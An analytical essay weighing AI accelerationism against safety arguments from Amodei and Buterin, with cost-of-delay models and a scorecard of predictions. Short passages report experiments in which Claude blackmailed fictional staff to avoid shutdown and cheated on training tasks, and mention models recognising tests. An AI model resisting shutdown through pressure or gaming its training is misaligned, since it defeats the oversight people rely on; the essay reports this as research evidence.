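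He has suggested sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year, and few accelerationists promise more. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and about four at 20%, compared with 35 at 2%.

He spends most of his time on risks mainly because he thinks he can make more difference there. Powerful market forces are already driving the technology and many of its benefits, so one more voice in favour adds little. The risks, he argues, depend much more on what people do. He also thinks that an AI company praising AI sounds like propaganda.

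This argument accepts the accelerationists' forecast but reaches a different recommendation, and its doubtful premise is that the benefits will come anyway. Amodei himself names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back, and he thinks bureaucracy slows clinical trials for no good reason. Someone who worked on those obstacles could have plenty of leverage too. That is a reason to reform drug approval, but it gives little reason to campaign for faster frontier models, which investors are already paying for.

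### Five risks and what to do about them

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion essay on risks, was published on 26 January 2026 and is about 20,000 words long. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for the remedies than for the warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appear in one country around 2027. He then lists five things that a national security adviser should worry about.

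| Risk | What could happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems act against people's wishes | Training a model's character, studying its internal workings, monitoring it in use, laws that require disclosure |
| Misuse for destruction | A small group gets expert help with a weapon, above all a biological one | Blocking dangerous answers, screening DNA orders, early detection of disease, air purification, fast vaccines |
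| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or drone armies | Refusing China chips and chip-making tools, arming democracies, legal limits on their own use of AI, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | Better data on jobs, reassigning staff, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Changes to human biology, relationships and purpose come too fast | Mainly trustworthy AI that helps people to foresee problems |

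On autonomy, Amodei rejects two opposite views. One is that a model could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could, which is close to Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. Amodei answers with experiments. In one, researchers told Claude they were about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other leading developers often did the same. Critics say such experiments entrap the model, but he replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

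Amodei argues that developers keep finding strange behaviour in their models, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that it becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the view that AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks people who hold that view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof.

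One of Anthropic's experiments supports both halves of his position. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises, but some of the exercises made cheating possible, and Claude cheated. It then began to act like a "bad person" in other ways too. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat because doing so would help the researchers understand the exercises. Claude still cheated, but no longer treated cheating as evidence of bad character. It is encouraging that the fix took little effort, but the original prohibition had looked sensible and still made Claude's behaviour worse.

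Amodei calls the inevitability view "doomerism", a term he also applies to any "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language from religion and science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his view, the backlash left policymakers paying attention to AI's opportunities just as the danger got closer. He thinks it is just as unhelpful for his own side to prophesy that AI will bring salvation.

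It's reasonable advice, although he doesn't entirely follow it. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and its section headings include a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a phrase from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. He differs from the people he criticises mostly in saying how he could be wrong. He writes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the risks may never materialise, so he wants governments to begin with limited rules and add stronger ones if the evidence justifies them.

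### Why the same forecast leads to safeguards

Andreessen and Amodei both accept that AI will help criminals and terrorists. Amodei adds that people who could make a biological weapon today have probably spent years in training and have careers to lose, and they seldom want to kill strangers. People who do want to kill strangers usually lack the skill, but an AI model that could guide anyone through the work would remove that barrier.

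Even a tiny risk per person can add up. If a billion people had access to such a model, and each had a one-in-ten-billion chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, there would be one attack every ten years on average. The chance of at least one within five years would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of these attacks would reduce that to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why Amodei can want the model on the market and still insist on the safeguards.

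Amodei himself raises the best objection, that few people may attempt an attack. It would take months of work, which disturbed people may not have the patience for, and the attacker could be among the victims. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes possible, but he doesn't want to rely on that for years.

He also does not share Andreessen's confidence in defence, at least for biology, where he expects much of the harm to come before any response. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks.

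He also shares the accelerationist premise that China must not lead, and thinks it is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. If the United States sells it none, democracies gain a buffer, and they can use part of it to build AI more carefully. He compares Huang's argument that America wins by selling its chips everywhere to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

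A lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in AI, however, because Chinese developers can use the chips they already own and learn from published research. The buffer also does no good if American companies use all of it to race each other, so Amodei wants a common legal framework for those companies.

He doubts that comparative advantage, which Andreessen relies on, would protect people's jobs if machines were far enough ahead of them. An AI system that can do an hour of human work in one second, but needs two seconds to explain the task to a person, saves time by doing the work itself. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

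### The race to the top

Anthropic builds powerful AI while warning that it is dangerous. It justifies this with a strategy it calls a "race to the top". A developer at the frontier adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still compete. Customers, employees and lawmakers come to expect the practice, and rivals copy it. A company with weaker models would have less influence over others' practices, and it couldn't study the behaviour of the most capable systems.

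Some evidence suggests that rivals do copy. Amodei says other companies have adopted parts of *constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Some have also installed *classifiers*, separate programs that block answers related to biological weapons.

Critics object that another strong competitor speeds up the race. It attracts money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere or not been invested at all, and each model it releases gives rivals another one to beat. Critics could add that Amodei and his co-founders were, by his own account, among the first to document the scaling laws, which describe how predictably AI improves with more computing power. Those findings gave other developers a good reason to buy more of it.

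Amodei replies that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He argues that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

The reply is plausible, but a lot depends on what "nearly" means. A few months' difference could matter if safety researchers were close to solving something, but would hardly matter otherwise. Any company in the race, even a careless one, could also give the same reply. To justify joining, Anthropic has to show that it does more to make the other companies safer than to speed them up.

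The classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A rival that removes its own saves that money and leaves other people to bear most of the risk. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma and fears that companies will remove their classifiers. A safety practice can spread through imitation when it also makes a better product, but one that only adds cost probably needs a law behind it.

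He more or less concedes this. He expects competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to concentrate on autonomy risks, and he writes that the worst developers can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he concludes. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that make large developers disclose their safety practices. So the race to the top is at most half of a strategy, and its critics are right that the race itself makes legislation, the other half, harder to achieve.

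### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin also wants acceleration, but he cares about the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed d/acc in a November 2023 blog post, "My techno-optimism", which the d/acc research group describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the idea that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and do so without giving more power to a central authority.

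He explains the combination by describing what happens when one part is missing. Acceleration without an emphasis on defence makes attack easy, and people will eventually accept whoever offers to protect them. Defence under central control makes the centre itself a danger. His example is Covid, where he thinks government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead.

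His main example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks before they spread. This time scientists sequence the virus, and the next day people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filters and ventilation are already cleaning indoor air everywhere. Some people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and after two months the virus is gone.

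The arithmetic shows why the filters have to come first. Suppose each infected person would normally infect five others, and clean air reduces this to two. If 60% of people then follow the advice so well that they infect nobody, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A hundred cases lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the same behaviour gives 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the outbreak doubles with every round. Early detection also helps, because if cases double every three days, an outbreak is 128 times smaller when it is detected three weeks sooner.

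The example partly answers Amodei's pessimism about biological defence. Filters work before anyone has detected a virus, so they don't depend on a fast response. But the margin is thin. If the people who follow the advice prevent only half of the infections they would have caused, each infected person infects an average of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 others and the outbreak grows. Filters also do nothing against diseases that spread through food or insects. And somebody has to install them in most of the world's buildings before a stronger biological tool reaches people who would misuse it.

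D/acc faces a harder problem, which is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Buterin wants tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. An air filter clearly qualifies, but protein design is a less clear case. Clark's newsletter describes a computer-only study in which researchers from Microsoft and several biosecurity organisations and DNA suppliers used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing 76,080 variants. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders recognised the natural versions well but often missed the redesigned ones. Even after the researchers helped to patch the software, no program caught every variant.

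The same kind of tool can help develop medicines. In this study it also helped defenders, because it exposed a gap in the screening before an attacker did. Clark expects the eventual answer to be a very large AI model, controlled by "some entity", that checks all the orders. That would be defensive, but it's the kind of central control Buterin wants to avoid.

Frontier AI models are even harder to classify because they have so many uses. The principle offers little guidance on whether to train the next model, although its advice on air filters is clear. People can still follow it without slowing anything down, and some have. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2024.

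Buterin found AI safety researchers' criticism especially compelling when they argued that, if superintelligence is about six years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability, which could apply to users, developers and companies that offer AI services. He would even consider holding owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security.

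If that isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. In the more advanced version, industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless it receives signatures from all three of a set of international bodies every week. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. Buterin admits that the scheme has gaps and would provide only limited extra time, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

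### Buterin and Verdon in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, released *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate between Buterin and Verdon. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, also took part. The debate lasts more than an hour and a half and moves from thermodynamics to open source, autonomous agents and whether AI should slow down. a16z rebroadcast it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), and described its main subjects as whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and the risks of concentrated power.

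Verdon's and Buterin's earlier statements on concentrated power are similar. Verdon told Lex Fridman in 2023 that he feared a cartel of large companies and the government. Buterin thinks a central authority is often the source of the danger it is supposed to prevent. Both like open source for that reason. But Buterin also worries that humans as a whole could lose power to AI, and he thinks decentralisation alone is not a good answer to that. If thousands of independent groups each run an AI system that nobody controls, power is widely spread, but people may still have very little of it.

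They disagree more about steering. Verdon has argued that regulators understand society too poorly to direct it. That is a fair objection to a detailed plan, and Buterin similarly thinks regulation tends to fit the present too closely. California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very strong model for $6 million.

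However, much of d/acc needs no detailed plan. Governments and donors can increase the number of air filters by paying for them. Verdon himself thinks markets select the AI systems people pay for, which implies that money can change what gets built. His scepticism is more convincing about frontier AI, where a donor with a few million dollars competes against hundreds of billions.

Verdon and Buterin disagree more sharply about delay. Verdon's slogan is that acceleration and death are the only two options, which rules out a pause. Buterin also thinks delay does harm, but he thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is plausible only if people use the year well, for example by securing computer networks and installing filters.

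Someone who shares Verdon's fear of cartels could fairly ask who would end the pause. Under Buterin's scheme, any one of the three bodies could keep the chips switched off by refusing to sign, and no rule requires it to resume signing after two years.

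## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

One inequality captures much of the disagreement between Verdon and Buterin about delay. A delay pays if the harm it averts is greater than the benefit it postpones:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > d × B

Whether to delay advanced AI depends on how much waiting would lower the chance of a catastrophe, how much harm the catastrophe would do, how many years the delay would last, and how much good the AI would do each year. Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths is about the good AI would do, while most warnings are about the chance of a catastrophe if developers go ahead now. But a high chance of catastrophe doesn't justify waiting unless waiting would lower it.

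Suppose only people now alive count, and every life counts equally. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives 63.6 million deaths for 2026, about 0.77% of the world's population. If advanced AI would halve deaths, a year's delay would mean about 32 million more deaths, or 0.38% of everyone alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.38 percentage points.

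If a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, that reduction is about five times what is needed to justify the delay. If the risk starts at 0.1%, a year's delay can't be justified, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, which would justify waiting three months at most.

The example assumes that AI starts halving deaths everywhere as soon as it arrives, and that a year's delay postpones the whole benefit by a year. If hospitals couldn't use the system for years anyway, and they spent the delay preparing for it, the delay would cause fewer deaths than the example suggests. The example also leaves out the greater wealth AI could bring, which would weaken the case for delay, and disasters that kill only some people, which would strengthen it. Finally, it assumes that people use the year to make AI safer.

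### Counting years and future people

Most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose AI would give each person it saves another ten years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. To break even in life-years, the delay then has to cut the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points (0.38 × 10/40).

If AI could cure ageing, the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify a year's delay would rise again. Someone who dies waiting for the cure loses centuries of life, but so does someone who dies in the catastrophe, so the extra years roughly cancel out. If AI prevented nearly all deaths, the required reduction would be close to the full annual death rate, 0.77 percentage points.

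The answer also depends on a person's own risk of dying. If AI would halve that risk, waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points for someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year, but by only about 0.03 points for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Both could calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same delay.

Counting future generations changes the result far more. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses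 a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If the future holds a billion equally good years, H in the inequality is a billion times B. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion, so a starting risk of 0.1% no longer rules out delay.

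Waiting also has dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it prolongs our exposure to them. If, to use invented numbers, those other risks total 0.1% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting helps until the AI risk falls to about 1%. At that point, another year would remove 0.1 percentage points of AI risk and add 0.1 percentage points of other risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derived a similar timing rule and was surprised how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

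### Bostrom's surgery

More than twenty years later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) did the calculation for people now alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die if nothing changes, whereas a person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, the comparison critics often use.

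His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an expected 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

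The 97% figure doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable if waiting a few years would reduce it to 50%. The figure also depends on valuing 1,400 years of life at exactly 35 times 40 years, and few people would stake their remaining life on those terms. Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

His timing model allows for waiting. He assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and that safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

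p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The same inequality applies at each moment. Waiting makes sense as long as the risk falls by more each year than the share of people who die that year but would have lived without the delay. With m₀ at 2.5%, m₁ at 0.07%, and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, p* is about 19%. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

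| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

There is less reason for a long delay before launch if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

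The wait before launch depends on what people value. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes a tenth of it each year, the wait is eight months in the basic model. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, and disappears if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan brings the wait back to about a year.

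The death rate matters even more. Bostrom sets the annual rate, m₀, at a constant 2.5% to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the share of people who actually die each year is 0.77%. His assumption therefore makes a delay of a few years look about three times as deadly as it is. With the actual rate, p* falls from 19% to about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the model's short wait is due in good part to this simplification.

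Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into two stages. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, safety researchers can only study weaker ones. Once one exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects safety to improve quickly for some weeks or months and then more slowly. A month of waiting therefore improves safety most just after the system is ready and before its wide release. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause in that second stage lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

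He also models safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests identify very dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests still help, because developers can launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. But if AI systems can recognise tests, as Clark and Amodei fear, a run of passes is weaker evidence than his model assumes.

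In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the whole approach, calling the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits the paper's case for developing AI quickly better than its case for slowing down near the end. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debating AI risk, objected more to counting only the welfare of people now alive. One argued that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Others noted that living people also care whether their children have good lives and whether the world goes on.

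Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this moral view as the whole truth, but that its implications are worth knowing because it could be part of a better view. That is a fair reason to write the paper. But a reader who gives even a little weight to future generations can't take the paper's waiting times as advice, because the 2003 calculation so strongly supports waiting longer.

### Jones on what growth is worth

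In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He starts from the value of a year of life, which he puts at about $250,000 for an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and every year of using it carries a chance δ of ending humanity. It's worth continuing as long as

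v(c) < g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, c. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. People should then keep using AI until they are so rich that they value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below today's 6, and they should stop at once. Jones says that he made up both risk figures. It is still striking that moving between them changes the answer from decades of AI to none.

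How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. (When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c.) If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 today and only 7 with infinite wealth, so nobody with those preferences would take much risk of dying to become richer.

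If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1 and AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use it for 40 years. By then they would consume 55 times as much as today, but they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached about 4%.

Jones then considers a single gamble on AI in which all the risk comes at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

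| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction. Longer life is a much better reason, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both improve the chance of being alive. The accelerationist case is therefore stronger when it rests on medicine than when it rests on growth alone, but it then depends heavily on whether AI would cut deaths quickly.

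In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains, as Bostrom's 2003 paper would suggest. But if AI halves deaths and brings infinite consumption, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% with γ at 2. Longer lives mean more people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare sees an enormous gain. If resources limit the population, however, longer lives have to be balanced by fewer births, and most of the gain disappears.

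Jones's limits, like Bostrom's 97%, compare using AI with never using it. Someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than live without AI for ever should still wait a year if waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 8%. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety work, and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it wasn't in his original results. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his table allows.

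### If a rival does not wait

The discussion so far assumes that all developers wait together. Suppose instead that one developer could cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% by waiting a year, but a careless rival might launch first, with a 12% risk. If the rival has a 60% chance of launching first, waiting raises the overall risk from 10% to 10.4% (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8%). With these invented numbers, and assuming that the rival's AI would bring the same benefits, waiting is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 45%.

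That supports the accelerationists' point about China, but only for a developer that waits alone. By the same numbers, each side has a good reason to want an agreement, because if both wait, the delay again passes by a factor of five. Bostrom notes that an agreement can break down through cheating, or drive the work into secret or military projects. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends automatically when someone catches up. But he thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

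Recursive self-improvement could make waiting even harder. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, the first laboratory to start it could gain the equivalent of a many-year lead, which gives everyone more reason to race. Ord still thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because by then people would be able to see the danger in existing systems. That hope is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually, but if they jump, the evidence may come too late for anyone to negotiate.

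### Where the probabilities come from

The inequality is only as reliable as the probabilities in it, which are mostly opinions. Researchers have collected these opinions for more than a decade. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a reissue of a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines could do most human jobs, then estimate the chance that far superior machines would follow within 30 years. The median answer was 90% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence but 50% among the most cited AI researchers, so anyone who cites expert estimates has to specify which experts gave them.

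AI Impacts, a research group, has since surveyed far more researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Most respondents to its 2023 survey thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but many of these optimists also gave a real chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A person who expects a good outcome and puts the chance of extinction at 5% is still an optimist by any ordinary standard, but their starting risk is 13 times the 0.38-point bar.

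In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement about AI risk. A group of forecasters worried about AI and a group of sceptics spent weeks reading, debating and looking for events that would change their minds. Neither group's typical estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved much, and the two still differed by orders of magnitude at the end. The typical sceptic's estimate was too low for a year's delay ever to be justified in the worked example, whereas the worried group's was easily high enough that it could be. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, which suggests that they disagreed largely about how fast AI would change the world.

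Severin Field's 2025 survey suggests that AI experts also disagree because they think of AI differently. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The experts who worried least also tended to know least about basic AI safety concepts. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, so the pattern doesn't show who is right.

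All these surveys ask how large the risk is, but the inequality depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless might give a very high p₀ and still see no use in a one-year pause, while someone who puts the risk at 5% but thinks another year of work would halve it has a strong case for waiting.

Uncertainty about the risk does not favour going ahead either. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is really 20%. If a year's work removes a tenth of whatever risk there is, the expected reduction is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 2, or about 0.41 percentage points, which is just above the threshold for justifying a year's delay. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the higher risk estimate, which the person thinks is probably wrong. An accelerationist could fairly ask where the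 20% and the tenth came from, but someone who rejects the delay also has to estimate both and has no better way to measure them.

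## How each side's predictions have held up

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance of extinction, but both camps have also made claims about jobs, software and the behaviour of AI systems that people can compare with what happened. If a camp's claims on these subjects were accurate, that is a reason to trust it a little more about extinction, but only a little, because someone can correctly predict how AI will affect programmers and still misjudge the risk of pandemics.

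The table has eight such claims, four from each side. Each comes from a leading figure or company, addresses a central issue in the dispute, and is specific enough for evidence to count against it. These criteria exclude, for example, Andreessen's comparison of delay with murder and every p(doom) estimate.

The verdict on a claim also depends on which version is judged. Fortune (2025) summarised Amodei's jobs forecast as a warning that AI would wipe out half of white-collar roles, but he said that AI *could* displace half of *entry-level* white-collar roles. In July 2023 he told senators that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. The spoken remarks quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* lack a condition that he put in writing, so the table uses the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). His forecast about code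 comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Andreessen's words come from his June 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) and the broadcasters' trade site NAB Amplify quote. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that Sacks posted his words on X in August 2025.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
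| Andreessen, June 2023 | "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will" | None | Still open, right so far |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | AI "doesn't have goals" | None | Failed as a guide to behaviour |
| Sacks, August 2025 | "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" | None | Borne out so far |
| Sacks, August 2025 | No model is improving itself so fast that it leaves rivals behind, and models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives | None | Partly right |
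| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2 is too open to misuse to release in full | None | Failed |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A "substantial risk" that AI could supply "all the missing pieces" of a biological attack, without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | Still open, with the 2025 evidence against it |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and later perhaps "essentially all" of it | September 2025 at the latest for 90%, March 2026 for the rest | Failed on the dates |
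| Amodei, 2025 | AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Still open |

All three of Amodei's claims have deadlines, but none of the accelerationists' claims do. Simply counting the verdicts would be unfair to Amodei, because a forecaster who gives dates will be wrong more often and more visibly than one who says "never".

### Jobs

So far the American employment figures favour the accelerationists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, essentially no change, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to WPXI's *US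 likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Factories and construction firms added 196,000 jobs between them, partly because of the boom in data centres for AI.

Sacks dismissed *apocalyptic* predictions, and 16 months later there has been no apocalypse. In May 2026 David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, repeated the firm's case, calling the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026).

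Unemployment is low partly because fewer people are looking for work, after a crackdown on immigration and many retirements, so the low rate shouldn't be given too much weight. Andreessen also predicted higher wages, but economists expected hourly pay to have grown by about 3% in the year to November, the weakest rise in nearly six years. That isn't the boom he described, though nothing ties the slow growth to AI.

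Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, argues that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 and the job losses still haven't come. For most of that time, though, AI couldn't do much of anyone's job. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could complete tasks that take 12 hours. If that is roughly right, the years before 2025 provide very little evidence about how AI will affect office work.

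The best evidence for Amodei comes from young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is compatible with this finding because the affected group could be a small share of the labour force. If two million young people would otherwise have held the most exposed jobs (an invented figure), a 19% shortfall would be 380,000 people, or about 0.2% of the American labour force of about 172 million. That would barely change the national unemployment rate, even if none of them found other work.

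Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would be much easier to see. If entry-level office jobs made up a tenth of all jobs, and nobody who lost one found another, unemployment would rise to about 9%. Nothing close to that had happened by the end of 2026, so the fast end of Amodei's range looks wrong, though the slow end is not until 2030. The gap among young workers could be the start of what he forecast, but it might also be a result of heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022, which left employers with less need of beginners.

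### Code and self-improvement

Amodei's forecast about programming was more precise, and it was wrong. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after the end of that period, Anthropic reported that Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code the company merged. Anthropic builds one of the leading coding models and its engineers use it constantly, so the share is probably lower at most other companies.

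Still, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. A forecast of 10% or 20% for mid-2026 would have been much further off than Amodei's, at least for his own company. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, and that prediction has held up well. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals.

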